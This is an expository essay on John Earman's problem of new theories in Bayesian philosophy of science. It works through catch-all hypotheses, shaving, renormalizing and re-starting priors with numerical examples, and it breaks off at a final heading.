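# Earman's problem of new theories: how a Bayesian can give probability to a theory nobody had thought of

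## Why a new theory has no place in a Bayesian's probabilities

The problem of new theories is a difficulty in Bayesian confirmation theory, the part of the philosophy of science that treats a scientist's confidence in a theory as a probability and studies how evidence should change it. Bayesians have a precise rule for responding to new evidence but none for responding to a new theory. The philosopher of science John Earman pressed the point in *Bayes or Bust?* (1992), his critical study of the Bayesian programme. When somebody invents a theory that nobody had considered, how much probability should it get, and which older theories should lose probability as a result? The problem is also called awareness growth, as Sara Aronowitz notes in *The Problem of New Theories*.

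### Bayes's rule with two theories

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. If several theories exclude one another and together cover every possibility, a Bayesian's credences in them must add up to 1. The usual defence of this requirement is that if someone's credences break the laws of probability, some series of bets in line with them would lose money in every possible state of the world. Daniel Garber (1983), in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, calls credences coherent when there is no such series of bets.

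Suppose a scientist thinks that exactly two theories, T1 and T2, could be true, and has no reason to favour either. Her prior, meaning her credence before a given piece of evidence comes in, is 0.5 for each. She then runs an experiment and observes a result, E. Each theory gives E a certain probability, which Bayesians call the theory's likelihood: 0.5 for T1 and 0.3 for T2. Evidence favours whichever theory made it more probable, and Bayes's theorem fixes by how much, as Hawthorne explains in *Bayesian Confirmation Theory*. For any theory T,

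P(T | E) = P(E | T) × P(T) / P(E)

where P(T | E) is the credence in T given E. The bottom line, P(E), is the total probability of the result, which comes from weighting each theory's likelihood by its prior and adding up.

| Theory | Prior | Likelihood of E | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| T2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.375 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.40 | 1 |

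The theorem is only arithmetic, and it relates credences that the scientist holds at a single moment. To change her credences over time, she needs a further rule, conditionalization. When she learns E, her new credence in a theory should equal her old credence in that theory given E. Her new credences, called posteriors, are therefore 0.625 for T1 and 0.375 for T2.

Aronowitz pictures probability as area, with a rectangle of area 1 divided among the possibilities. Here there are four: T1 with E (0.25), T1 without E (0.25), T2 with E (0.15) and T2 without E (0.35). When the scientist learns E, she cuts away the two regions without E, a total area of 0.60, and stretches the remaining 0.40 by a factor of 2.5 to fill the rectangle again. Conditionalization only removes possibilities and rescales those that remain.

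### A third theory turns up

Now somebody invents T3, which is incompatible with both T1 and T2, and works out that it gives E a likelihood of 0.9. T3 looks like a serious candidate, because E has only an even chance if T1 is true and is mildly surprising if T2 is. To find her credence in T3 using Bayes's theorem, the scientist needs a prior for T3.

The Bayesian's probabilities cover only T1, T2, E and their combinations, so neither P(T3) nor P(T3 | E) has a value. It doesn't help if she reasons that T1 and T2 already take up all her credence, and that any theory excluding both must therefore have probability zero. With a prior of zero, Bayes' theorem gives P(T3 | E) = 0.9 × 0 / 0.40 = 0, and the probability will stay at zero after every later piece of evidence, however well T3 predicts it. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, describe the new theory both as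 absent from the model and as having, in effect, a probability of zero.

Suppose she gives T3 a credence of 0.2 and leaves the others alone, so that her total is now 1.2. If she treats her credences as fair prices for tickets that pay 1 when the named theory is true, she will pay 1.20 for three tickets of which at most one can win, and she will lose at least 0.20. The philosopher Clark Glymour (1980), in *Why I Am Not a Bayesian*, did not find such betting arguments conclusive, since a person can also avoid the loss by declining some of the bets. But credences that add up to 1.2 are no longer probabilities, and it is hard to see how she would still be a Bayesian. T3's share has to come out of the 1 that she has already assigned. Conditionalization can take credence away from T1, but only by moving it to something else in the rectangle.

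A Bayesian also cannot get a credence in T3 by conditionalizing on the fact that someone has proposed it. She would need an earlier credence in that fact, and an earlier credence in T3 given that fact, and she can have neither if she had never thought of T3.

Wenmackers and Romeijn give a more everyday example of how badly things can go wrong. A food inspector wants to know whether a restaurant takes the legally required precautions against *Salmonella*. She assumes that each dish has a 1% chance of infection in a careful kitchen and a 20% chance in a careless one. She orders five dishes, tests each with a strip, and gets five positives. The likelihood of that result is one in ten billion for the careful kitchen and 0.00032 for the careless one. If she began with equal priors (an assumption added here so that the result can be calculated), her credence that the kitchen is careless is now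 about 0.9999997. Then it occurs to her that the strips may be contaminated, in which case every dish would test positive, infected or not.

At this point she stops ordering food, and Wenmackers and Romeijn think she is right to. An inspector who could only conditionalize would have no reason to stop, because a sixth positive strip would multiply the odds in favour of the careless kitchen by another twenty. Her near-certainty came from comparing only two hypotheses, and she could not have learned from the arithmetic that her list was too short.

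### Glymour and the ideal Bayesian

For conditionalization to remain the only rule for changing credences, the scientist must have had every possible theory in her rectangle from the beginning, including, as Wenmackers and Romeijn point out, those that nobody has developed yet. T3 would then have had a prior all along, and its invention would add nothing to the rectangle.

Glymour encountered this proposal while discussing a slightly different problem, the problem of old evidence, which is how evidence already known can support a theory that comes later. Scientists, he observed, often argue for a theory from facts they knew long before the theory existed. Copernicus relied on observations made over millennia, and Newton argued for universal gravitation from Kepler's laws. In 1915 Einstein supported his new field equations by showing that they explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit that astronomers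 had established more than half a century earlier. Other physicists found the argument very strong, yet on the Bayesian account it should have had no force. If scientists already know E, their credence in E is 1, and so is their credence in E given any theory T that they have not ruled out. By Bayes's theorem, P(T | E) then equals P(T). If E is instead merely very probable and T entails it, the credence in T still hardly changes.

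One reply Glymour considered was that "an ideal Bayesian would never suffer the embarrassment of a novel theory". He thought this beside the point. Bayesian confirmation theory is supposed to explain how scientists argue by assuming that good scientists are, at least about science, approximately ideal Bayesians. But good scientists do meet novel theories, and they argue for them from old facts. An ideal Bayesian who never met a novel theory would not be a good approximation to them in the respect that needs explaining.

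Every theory of rationality idealizes, so a Bayesian may feel that this criticism is unfair. Some idealizations are harmless because what they leave out makes little difference to the question, but it is hard to say that about the invention of theories in an account of how science works. The ideal also gives no guidance to a scientist faced with T3, because she cannot go back and think of it sooner.

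Old evidence and new theories pose different problems, and either can occur without the other, although Glymour treated them as one problem and they do occur together in the historical cases. Suppose somebody proposes T3 before the experiment, when T1 and T2 each have a credence of 0.5. No old evidence is involved, but the credences already add up to 1, which leaves none for T3. The problem of old evidence can also occur without a new theory. In *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence*, Ellery Eells describes a scientist who formulates a theory first and discovers the evidence afterwards. Years later, the evidence has a credence of 1 and can no longer raise her confidence in the theory, although it still seems to be good evidence for it.

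The running example also shows that the two problems are distinct. If the scientist has somehow assigned T3 a credence of x, the problem of new theories is settled. She now wants to give T3 credit for having made E so likely. But she already knows E, so conditionalizing on it again leaves her credence in T3 at x, even though the likelihood of 0.9 was T3's whole attraction.

An obvious repair is to use the credence she would have had in E if she had not yet learned it. Here that is easy to imagine, since a single experiment settled the matter. Glymour doubted that real cases are so simple. Le Verrier calculated Mercury's anomaly in the middle of the nineteenth century, Simon Newcomb got a substantially higher figure around 1890, and Eric Doolittle reached nearly Newcomb's value by a wholly different method in 1912. Confidence in the anomaly built up over decades, so there is no single earlier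 credence to use.

Garber answers that Einstein did learn something new in 1915, namely that his theory accounted for the anomaly, and that this discovery, rather than the anomaly itself, raised his confidence. Glymour had already thought a similar suggestion was on the right track, though he doubted that the relation between theory and evidence could be plain logical entailment. Eva and Hartmann (2019), in *On the Origins of Old Evidence*, count old evidence among the most pressing challenges to Bayesian accounts of science and find no solution that philosophers accept as definitive. For T3, the difficulty is that a discovery about a theory can raise a scientist's credence in it only if she already has one. Wenmackers and Romeijn therefore consider the problem of new theories more fundamental than the problem of old evidence, and deal with it first.

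### Earman's two kinds of theory change

Earman discussed new theories in a chapter on Bayes and Thomas Kuhn. Kuhn, a historian of science, had divided science into long periods of normal science, when researchers work within a shared framework, and revolutions, when they replace it. Earman distinguished two ways a new theory can arrive. In the milder case, the theory states a possibility that scientists had failed to recognize within the space of possibilities they already accepted. In the more radical case, the space itself has to change.

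Suppose astronomers in 1800 agree that the sun attracts the planets with a force that weakens as some power of the distance. According to T1 the power is 2, and according to T2 it is 3. T3 might be the same law with a power of 2.1, which they could have stated but didn't. It might instead be general relativity, in which gravity is the curvature of spacetime and no force pulls on the planets. They didn't have the words to state that theory.

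The milder form can only happen to people who are not logically omniscient, meaning that they don't already know every logical truth and every possibility that can be stated. A logically omniscient astronomer would have known that 2 and 3 are not the only powers, so she would have given T3 some credence from the start. Real astronomers overlook such possibilities, and the standard Bayesian framework makes no allowance for this. Eells shows that assuming logical omniscience amounts to little more than assuming the ordinary axioms of probability, which require credence 1 in every logical truth and require credences in incompatible propositions to add. Garber found this demand absurd and argued that not knowing the smallest prime above one million should be no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

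Logical omniscience helps less with the radical form of the problem. A reasoner may know every logical consequence of every sentence in her language and still have no sentence for curved spacetime. She could have T3 in advance only if her omniscience extended to languages that nobody yet speaks, which goes well beyond knowing logic.

Aronowitz draws a closely related distinction, between refinement and expansion, and traces it back to Earman. In her example, there are pears in the fridge, and she at first assumes they came from her roommate's shopping. If she divides "pears" into pears from a shop and pears from a farm, she refines a possibility she already had. If it then occurs to her that her friend Nina, who grows pears, may have made a surprise visit, she expands her list to include a possibility that was outside it. Her distinction does not quite match Earman's. Nina's visit was never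 on the list, but it is hardly a revolution in how anyone sees the world, and Earman's milder form would seem to cover it. T3 likewise falls outside the list of T1 and T2 whether it is a new exponent or a new physics. Aronowitz adds that most writers treat the difference as one of degree.

Restricting Bayesian methods to normal science does little to avoid the problem, as Earman recognized. If a revolution is any occasion on which scientists must draw on credence held back for unknown theories, then, in words that Aronowitz quotes from him, "such revolutions occur with monotonous frequency", and the part of science left to the Bayesian "threatens to shrink to the vanishing point". Scientists propose new exponents, mechanisms and sources of error all the time. A Bayesian who wants to describe ordinary research therefore needs some procedure for adding T3, and the most natural one is to have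 kept back a little credence for it.

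## Keeping probability in reserve for theories not yet thought of

The scientist could have allowed from the start that T1 and T2 might both be false by adding a catch-all hypothesis, the hypothesis that none of the theories so far formulated is true. Suppose she gives T1 and T2 a prior of 0.4 each and the catch-all the remaining 0.2. Her list now covers every possibility. T3 is incompatible with T1 and T2, so it falls under the catch-all even though she has never heard of it, and she can give it some of the catch-all's 0.2 when someone proposes it.

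The name "catch-all" comes from Abner Shimony, a physicist and philosopher. In his 1970 essay *Scientific Inference*, he made the catch-all part of a Bayesian account of science that he called tempered personalism.

### Shimony's tempered personalism

A personalist holds that a prior is a person's degree of belief, constrained only by the laws of probability. In *Rationality and Objectivity in Science or Tom Kuhn Meets Tom Bayes*, Wesley Salmon found the unrestricted version of this view frightening. A scientist could give a theory a tiny prior because she had a hangover or disliked its inventor's politics, and her credences would still be coherent.

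Shimony let priors differ from person to person but added what he called the tempering condition. In *Vindication*, he requires that any seriously proposed hypothesis get a prior high enough to give it "a chance to be accepted at the conclusion of an investigation". Two scientists may start with credences of 0.6 and 0.1 in the same theory, but neither may start so close to zero that no evidence they could collect would lead them to accept it. Shimony credits the idea to Harold Jeffreys, who published it in 1939.

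How close to zero a prior can be without causing trouble depends on the investigation. A prior of 0.001 is no great obstacle if ten cheap experiments can each double the theory's odds, since together they multiply the odds by 1,024. The same prior may prevent the theory from becoming probable if astronomers can test it only at a single eclipse.

As Salmon summarizes it, Shimony's case for these priors rests on experience. Theories that serious scientists seriously propose do sometimes succeed, so none of them should get a negligible prior. But science is also difficult, and the winning theory was often one that nobody had conceived when the debate began. The theories on the list should therefore get fairly low priors, and the catch-all a fairly high one. Wenmackers and Romeijn describe the catch-all as Shimony's way of representing open-mindedness and connect it with Cromwell's rule, the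 statistician Dennis Lindley's advice to use priors of 0 and 1 only for logical falsehoods and logical truths.

They also report that Shimony advised against giving the catch-all a number. A scientist can follow this advice and still think the catch-all's prior is fairly high, since she may well suspect that she has missed something without being able to say whether the probability is 0.2 or 0.4. But the advice is awkward to follow because the probabilities must sum to 1. If T1 and T2 have 0.4 each, the catch-all has 0.2 whether or not she writes it down. She can withhold that number only by reading her other numbers as conditional on either T1 or T2 being true, which takes her back to 0.5 for each.

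The philosopher Paul Teller accepted the tempering condition but objected that Shimony had not made clear what counts as a serious proposal. This matters because a Bayesian with a limited reserve of probability cannot give a share to every idle suggestion. Shimony had recognized that a precise definition would be arbitrary, but that without one too much would depend on personal judgment. He counted a proposal as serious if its author made it in circumstances that have tended to produce good hypotheses. He preferred to apply this criterion generously, so that an author without credentials could qualify by working to the standards of successful scientific institutions.

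Teller also objected that nobody can settle a priori whether serious proposals are more likely than other hypotheses to be close to the truth, because that is a question of fact. Shimony conceded that he had probably separated the a priori and empirical parts of his argument too sharply. He still thought that the historical record would not be enough, because one has to extrapolate a long way from past successes to untested theories. He filled the gap with the practical argument that someone who gives serious proposals no preference is in effect giving up on systematic knowledge, and gains nothing by it.

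This is a reasonable argument for giving T3 a real chance once somebody has proposed it. It is a weaker argument for giving probability to the catch-all, which nobody proposes as a theory. The case for keeping probability in reserve has to rest on how often scientists' lists of theories have turned out to be incomplete.

### How probable the catch-all makes the evidence

When the scientist observes E, she needs a likelihood for every hypothesis on her list. E has a probability of 0.5 given T1 and 0.3 given T2, but it is hard to see what its probability could be given "none of the above". In a discussion published in 1962, the statistician Leonard Savage argued that anyone can complete a list of hypotheses by adding "something else", provided she thinks it improbable. He admitted that the likelihoods given "something else" would be vague. Barnard replied in *The “catch-all” factor* that nobody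 knows the probability of a penny landing heads given "something else".

The catch-all is true if any theory inside it is true, so its likelihood is an average of theirs, weighted by their probabilities. An example in *The Appraisal of Theories* (Salmon 1990) helps to show why nobody can work out that average. Ptolemy put the earth at rest in the centre of the universe, and Copernicus had it circling the sun. Galileo saw Venus go through a full set of phases, which is impossible on Ptolemy's system. But astronomers could see no yearly shift in the positions of the stars, which was hard to explain on Copernicus's system unless the stars were extremely far away. Tycho Brahe proposed that the sun circles the earth while the other planets circle the sun, and his system gives both observations a likelihood of 1.

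Tycho's system would have been in the catch-all for somebody who had thought only of Ptolemy's and Copernicus's. But so would countless systems that get both observations wrong, and she would have had no idea how to weigh them. Salmon concludes that she would have to predict the future history of science to estimate the catch-all's likelihood.

In the running example, the scientist multiplies each prior by the corresponding likelihood. This gives 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 for T1, 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 for T2, and 0.2 × L for the catch-all, where L is its unknown likelihood. If L is 0, her posterior for T1 is 0.20 / 0.32, or 0.625. If L is 1, it is 0.20 / 0.52, or about 0.38. She has no basis for guessing L, but if she guesses 0.4, halfway between the other two likelihoods, her posteriors are 0.5 for T1, 0.3 for T2 and 0.2 for the catch-all.

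A tempting response is to keep the reserve so small that L hardly matters. Suppose a theory T has a prior of 0.99, the catch-all has 0.01, and T gives the evidence a likelihood of only 0.001. Then

P(T | E) = 0.00099 / (0.00099 + 0.01 × L)

If L is 0, T's posterior is 1. If L is also 0.001, T stays at 0.99. With L at 0.1 it falls to about 0.5, and with L at 1 to about 0.09. So a scientist who was almost certain of T can end up with a posterior anywhere from about 0.09 to 1, depending on L, and she has no value for L.

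Fitelson and Thomason (2008), in *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore even very implausible theories*, find that Bayesians who write about the history of science sometimes overlook the need to consider such theories. They imagine that every photograph and measurement from space has shown an earth with four corners and roughly straight edges. In their example, people before the first satellites had a credence of 0.999999 that the earth is roughly a sphere resting on nothing. Nobody had mentioned a tetrahedral earth, which they suppose deserved a prior of one in ten million. The sphere's posterior is about 0.001 if they include the tetrahedron in the calculation, but about 0.99999 if they leave it out because it is so improbable.

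They conclude that a Bayesian may ignore very improbable or unknown theories only if at least one known theory makes the evidence reasonably probable, or she is certain that no unknown theory makes it very probable. They suspect that in the history of science often neither condition holds. Even when a known theory makes the evidence reasonably probable, only a small reserve is harmless. The probability of E given T1 was 0.5, but T1's posterior could still be anything from 0.38 to 0.625, because the scientist had kept a reserve as large as 0.2. Her posteriors become less definite as she reserves more probability for unknown theories.

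### Comparing only the theories on the list

Salmon's way round the problem is to stop asking how probable a theory is and ask only how it compares with a rival. He divides Bayes's theorem for T1 by Bayes's theorem for T2. Both have the same bottom line, P(E), which is where the catch-all comes in, so it cancels:

P(T1 | E) / P(T2 | E) = [P(T1) / P(T2)] × [P(E | T1) / P(E | T2)]

In the running example the priors are equal and the likelihoods are 0.5 and 0.3, so T1 is now about 1.67 times as probable as T2, whatever the value of L. Salmon thinks this ratio is all scientists need. He agrees with Kuhn that scientists never judge a theory in isolation and don't abandon an old one until they have a rival to replace it. Nobody can adopt the catch-all and work with it, so it is not a rival in that sense.

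Ratios also make it easier to add a new theory. When T3 appears, the scientist only has to judge how plausible it is compared with T1. She isn't assigning probabilities that must add up to 1, so she doesn't have to decide which theory's probability to lower to give some to T3.

Salmon acknowledges that this approach gives the Bayesian only comparative evaluations. She can say that T1 is more probable than T2 but not whether T1 is probably true, and both may be improbable. The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo, commenting on Barnard's exchange with Savage, objects that such comparisons can favour one hypothesis over another even when nobody can say that there is evidence for either.

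One of Salmon's cases illustrates the loss. In the 1830s physicists were choosing between the theory that light is a wave and the theory that it is a stream of particles. David Brewster had found that some gases absorb light at very precise wavelengths while letting through light of almost the same wavelength. He could not explain this with the particle theory, which he favoured, and the wave theorists could not explain it either. The explanation came only with atomic physics, and Salmon remarks that, with hindsight, the catch-all "was looking very strong at this point". A ratio comparing only the wave and particle theories would have left out the strength of the catch-all, which was arguably the most important thing to learn from the absorption lines.

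### Shaving

Suppose the scientist keeps the catch-all and accepts her guess about its likelihood. After the experiment she has a credence of 0.5 in T1, 0.3 in T2 and 0.2 in the catch-all. Now somebody proposes T3. Shaving means taking the new theory's probability out of the catch-all and leaving the old theories' probabilities unchanged. In the picture of credence as area, she divides the catch-all's region and labels one part T3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* give a medical example. When researchers discover a new disease, doctors can take it out of the catch-all and name it as a possible cause of their patients' symptoms.

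The method is attractive partly because the credences still add up to 1. It also leaves the credences in T1 and T2 unchanged, which seems right if all that has happened is that someone has thought of a new theory. Earman, quoted by Wenmackers and Romeijn, writes that the catch-all "serves as a well for initial probabilities for as yet unborn theories".

Shaving does not determine how much probability T3 should get. The scientist already knows E, so she cannot raise T3's share by conditionalizing on it, and must include any credit for predicting E when she sets that share. Suppose she gives T3 half of the catch-all's probability, and gives every later theory half of the catch-all's probability at the time.

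| New theory | Its credence | Left in the catch-all | New evidence needed to draw level with T1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 5 to 1 |
| T4 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 10 to 1 |
| T5 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 20 to 1 |
| T6 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 | 40 to 1 |
| T7 | 0.00625 | 0.00625 | 80 to 1 |

The last column shows how many times more probable the new evidence must be under the new theory than under T1 for the two theories to end up equally probable. T7, the fifth new theory, needs evidence that favours it 80 to 1. If someone had thought of it before the other new theories, it would have started with a probability of 0.1, sixteen times as high. Yet the order in which people think of theories has no obvious bearing on which is true.

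This is the first of the two objections that Wenmackers and Romeijn report from Earman: shaving leads to smaller and smaller probabilities for later theories. The second is that it does not adequately describe scientific revolutions, in which the new theory is radically new. (They argue that neither objection touches their own catch-all, which has no definite probability.)

Gravity illustrates the second objection. An astronomer in 1800 who reserved 0.2 for other theories would probably have been thinking of other powers of the distance, or perhaps of an unfamiliar force. Her 0.2 also covered general relativity, since she had not formulated it, but she could not have taken that theory into account when she chose the figure. Her old theories also assumed that space is flat, and general relativity showed that this assumption could be given up. That seems to be a reason to reconsider the old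 theories before any new observation, yet shaving leaves their probabilities unchanged. Leaving them unchanged is much easier to defend if T3 only changes the exponent.

### Whether shaving breaks Shimony's own condition

The first objection is that Shimony's account seems to violate its own requirement. He introduced the catch-all to keep science open to new theories, and he required a real chance for every serious one. If T7 is as serious as T3, a credence of 0.00625 in T7 may seem too low to count as a real chance.

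The fifth new theory, T7, can probably still overcome its handicap of 80 to 1. Suppose T7 gives some repeatable result a probability of 0.9 and T1 gives it 0.5. Each time the result occurs, the odds of T7 against T1 grow by a factor of 1.8, so eight such results in a row are enough. T3 would have needed three. By the twentieth new theory the handicap is about 2.6 million to 1, but 26 results would overcome even that. Although the credences shrink very fast, each new theory needs only one or two more results than the last. In a field where experiments are cheap, a scientist could go on halving for a long time and still satisfy Shimony. She could not do so where evidence is scarce, and since every investigation ends at some point, enough halvings will leave a serious theory with no chance of acceptance.

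The share of her reserve that she gives each new theory also matters a lot. The next table shows how strong the evidence for successive new theories must be to make them as probable as T1, if she starts with the same reserve of 0.2 but divides it differently.

| Share given to each new theory | 1st | 5th | 10th | 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of what remains | 5 to 1 | 80 to 1 | 2,560 to 1 | 2.6 million to 1 |
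| A tenth of what remains | 25 to 1 | 38 to 1 | 65 to 1 | 185 to 1 |
| A flat 0.01 | 50 to 1 | 50 to 1 | 50 to 1 | 50 to 1 |

If she gives each new theory a tenth of the remaining reserve, the probabilities decline slowly, although the first theory starts with a lower probability than it would under a larger share. If she gives each theory 0.01, the first twenty use up the whole reserve of 0.2. The twenty-first then gets zero, which no evidence can raise, and this violates the tempering condition. The steep decline in Earman's objection therefore comes from giving out large shares, but no way of dividing the reserve avoids the problem altogether, because only a limited number of theories can get any minimum above zero that she chooses.

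All this assumes that she learns nothing between one invention and the next. In practice, evidence can raise the catch-all's probability. Suppose that after T7 she gets a result whose likelihood is 0.01 on every listed theory and 0.1 on the catch-all. The catch-all's probability then rises from about 0.006 to about 0.06, which leaves much more for the next theory. A reserve should behave this way, since a result that is improbable on every known theory is a good reason to expect a new one. But Salmon called the likelihood on the catch-all intractable, so she can't say how much the catch-all's probability has risen.

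She could also give up fixed shares and assign each theory whatever credence it seems to deserve. That is less arbitrary, because a plausible later theory can then get more than a less plausible earlier one. But a new theory still can't get more than the catch-all has left, which is 0.0125 just before T7 arrives. T7 can't get more than that even if every physicist who hears of it finds it more plausible than T1. To give it more, she would have to take credence from theories already on the list.

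## Renormalizing, starting again, and Earman's verdict

After the experiment, a scientist who kept no reserve has a credence of 0.625 in T1 and 0.375 in T2, so any credence she gives T3 has to come from those two. Renormalizing means multiplying her credences in all the old theories by the same factor to make room for the new one. If she gives T3 a credence of 0.2, the factor is 0.8, and her credences in T1 and T2 fall to 0.5 and 0.3.

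T1 is still five-thirds as probable as T2. This seems right, because she got that ratio by comparing the two theories with the evidence, and the evidence hasn't changed. Strevens (2012), in *Notes on Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, describes the procedure as a tax on the existing theories. In an exercise he connects it with Jeffrey conditionalization, which generalizes the usual rule to cases where someone becomes more or less confident of a proposition without becoming certain. If the scientist's credence in T3 moves to 0.2, Jeffrey's rule multiplies the probability of everything incompatible with T3 by 0.8, just as renormalizing does.

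But Jeffrey's rule and renormalizing both take the 0.2 as given. The scientist could have chosen 0.05 or 0.7 and still preserved the ratio of T1 to T2. She also can't avoid the choice by giving every new theory the same share, because that puts early theories at a disadvantage, as shaving did with late ones. If each new theory gets 0.2 when it arrives, T3 will have shrunk to about 0.08 by the time T7 gets its 0.2, even if nobody has found any evidence against T3.

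The ratio may also need to change. Aronowitz takes this objection from Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson and illustrates it with the pears in her fridge. Once she thinks of farm pears, she realizes that her roommate, who always goes to a big supermarket, would not have bought them. The probability that the roommate went shopping then falls relative to the probability that nobody did, just because Aronowitz has thought of a new possibility.

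The same thing can happen to T1 and T2. Suppose T2 relies on an unfamiliar force, which had counted heavily against it. T3 relies on the same force and shows that it fits neatly with established physics. T2 now looks more plausible than before but T1 doesn't, so multiplying both their probabilities by a common factor can't represent the change.

### Re-starting the priors

The scientist can allow for such effects by re-starting her priors, which means assigning new priors to the old and new theories as if she did not yet have the evidence, then conditionalizing on it again. If she gives each of the three theories a prior of 1/3 and multiplies by the likelihoods of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.9, she gets 0.167, 0.1 and 0.3. Dividing each by their total, 0.567, gives her new credences. If she thinks instead that T2 should have twice T1's prior, and T3 a higher prior than either, she might start from 1/6,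 1/3 and 1/2.

| Procedure | T1 | T2 | T3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone thinks of T3 | 0.625 | 0.375 | none |
| Renormalizing, with 0.2 for T3 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Re-starting from 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| Re-starting from 1/6, 1/3, 1/2 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.71 |

In the last row T2 has become more probable than T1. E still favours T1 by 5 to 3, but the new priors favour T2 by a larger ratio, 2 to 1.

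Renormalizing is a special case of re-starting. As long as the new priors for T1 and T2 are equal, the two theories end up in the ratio 5 to 3, whatever prior T3 gets. With priors of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, the posteriors are exactly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. So when the scientist gave T3 a credence of 0.2 after the experiment, she was in effect judging that it had deserved a prior of 0.1, less than a quarter of T1's. That may be too little for a serious candidate, and she might not have noticed if she had thought only about the 0.2.

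### Choosing priors when the evidence is already in

The new priors are harder to justify. Equal priors are less neutral than they look, because they depend on how one counts theories. If T3 comes in two versions that both give E a likelihood of 0.9, and she counts them separately, each of the four theories gets a prior of 1/4. The two versions of T3 then have a combined posterior of about 0.69, compared with 0.53 when T3 counted as a single theory.

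A second possibility is to ask what she would have thought if she had known about T3 but not about E. The philosophers Colin Howson and Peter Urbach recommend this as a solution to the problem of old evidence, following a suggestion that Glymour had considered and rejected. Strevens calls it replaying history and doubts it for several reasons. One is that it breaks the rule of conditionalization, which tells the scientist to use her present credence in E. Howson and Urbach answer that nobody ever follows this rule, since by the time a scientist does the calculation she already knows E. Strevens thinks they have mistaken the practical difficulty of doing several things at once for a theoretical one.

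Like Glymour, he doubts there is a definite answer. If astronomers established E before she was born, subtracting it may leave her with no definite set of opinions. She could borrow the opinions people held before the discovery, but it isn't clear why their priors should be hers.

She can still look for considerations that have nothing to do with E. T3 may be simpler than its rivals, or fit better with what physicists know about other phenomena, or resemble theories that have succeeded before. These seem to be legitimate grounds for a prior even if she thinks of them after the experiment, but she probably can't use them to decide whether the prior should be 1/3 or 1/2.

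E may still influence her new priors. In the crudest version of the mistake, she takes 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 as her new priors and conditionalizes on E again. She gets about 0.48, 0.17 and 0.35, which makes T1 nearly 2.8 times as probable as T2. She has counted one experiment twice, since the 0.5 and 0.3 already reflected it.

She can also count E twice in a way that is harder to notice. T3 first impressed her because it made E so likely. If that is part of why she thinks T3 is good enough to deserve a prior of 1/2, then the 0.71 counts E twice. To avoid this, she would have to judge T3's merits apart from its success with E, and she can't check by calculation whether she has done so.

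Strevens thinks the other extreme, giving T3 no credit for E if its inventor designed it to fit, is at odds with scientific practice. Einstein designed special relativity to treat moving magnets and moving coils symmetrically, and it surely deserves credit for doing so. Suspicion of a designed fit is better founded when the theory has an adjustable number that could have accommodated almost any result. Suppose an astronomer picks a power of 2.1 for the law of gravity because it fits the observations. The observations support the figure of 2.1 but not the general idea that the force weakens as some power of the distance, because another power would have fitted another result.

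### What Earman concluded

Earman describes shaving and finds it inadequate. The precise versions of the other two procedures come from other writers, and Earman speaks more loosely of scientists redistributing their probabilities over the competing theories. A rule that preserves the old ratios is central to Wenmackers and Romeijn's later proposal and to the economists' theory of reverse Bayesianism. Wenmackers and Romeijn think that standard Bayesianism leaves a scientist to start again when a new theory appears.

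Earman concludes that new theories bring non-Bayesian shifts, changes of credence that do not come from conditionalizing on evidence. He repeated the argument in a 1993 essay on Kuhn and Rudolf Carnap. The philosopher John Worrall quotes and criticizes that essay in "Kuhn, Bayes and 'Theory-Choice'", a chapter in Nola and Sankey's collection *After Popper, Kuhn and Feyerabend* (2000). Earman calls it "literally nonsensical" to conditionalize on the news that someone has just introduced a theory, even in the mild kind of revolution, where scientists had merely overlooked the theory.

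When scientists redistribute their credences, they typically have a great deal of experimental and theoretical information, which they use to argue about which theories are plausible. Earman describes the use of such plausibility arguments as "an art form for which there currently exists no taxonomy". He calls the redistribution "arational" because no formal rule governs it. He denies that it is irrational, since scientists have reasons for what they do, but he agrees with Kuhn that these reasons persuade without proving.

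Earman's view is closer to Salmon's than the word "arational" suggests. Salmon also relied on plausibility arguments, which he regarded as part of a theory's justification and represented by its prior. Worrall explains that he and Salmon used priors to account for the personal element Kuhn found in scientists' choices between theories, whereas Earman locates it in how scientists reassign probabilities after the set of possibilities has changed. For a scientist who re-starts her priors, the two accounts are much the same, because she makes the judgments Salmon wanted again whenever someone has a new idea.

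### Alternatives to general relativity

Earman thought such shifts were common in ordinary research, so Bayesians could not treat them as confined to scientific revolutions. The testing of general relativity shows why he thought they were unavoidable.

Earman wanted to combine Bayesian methods with eliminative induction, in which scientists support a theory by ruling out its rivals. This can succeed only if they have a suitable list of rivals. According to Worrall, what scientists already know must leave finitely many possibilities, or at least let them divide the possibilities into finitely many groups. If general relativity has beaten only the two or three alternatives somebody happened to think of, its success may owe more to the shortness of the list than to its being right about gravity. The food inspector with contaminated test strips was in that position after her fifth positive result.

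For decades after 1915, physicists did not systematically survey the alternatives to general relativity. From the 1960s, physicists including Kip Thorne and Clifford Will set out to map the possible theories of gravity. One large group, which includes general relativity, consists of metric theories, in which falling bodies follow the geometry of a curved spacetime whatever they are made of. Very precise experiments have found that different materials fall at the same rate, which counts against many theories outside this group.

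Physicists then found that ten numbers are enough to describe what a wide range of metric theories predict when gravity is weak and bodies move slowly, as in the solar system. One of these numbers, gamma, measures how much a given mass curves the space around it. Gamma is 1 in general relativity and has other values in some rival theories. Astronomers can test many theories at once by measuring how far the sun bends starlight or delays a radio signal. A result very close to 1 eliminates every theory in the range that predicts a substantially different value, including theories nobody has written down.

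Elimination on this scale depends on the earlier exploration, which produces non-Bayesian shifts. When a physicist works out a new kind of metric theory, or realizes that there is a whole family of them, her colleagues have to assign it a credence for the first time. They do this during normal science, not a revolution, since they accept general relativity and are doing specialized research in an established field. If Bayesianism applied only between these shifts, it would leave out the work that makes the later eliminations convincing.

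### Whether the shift must cost money

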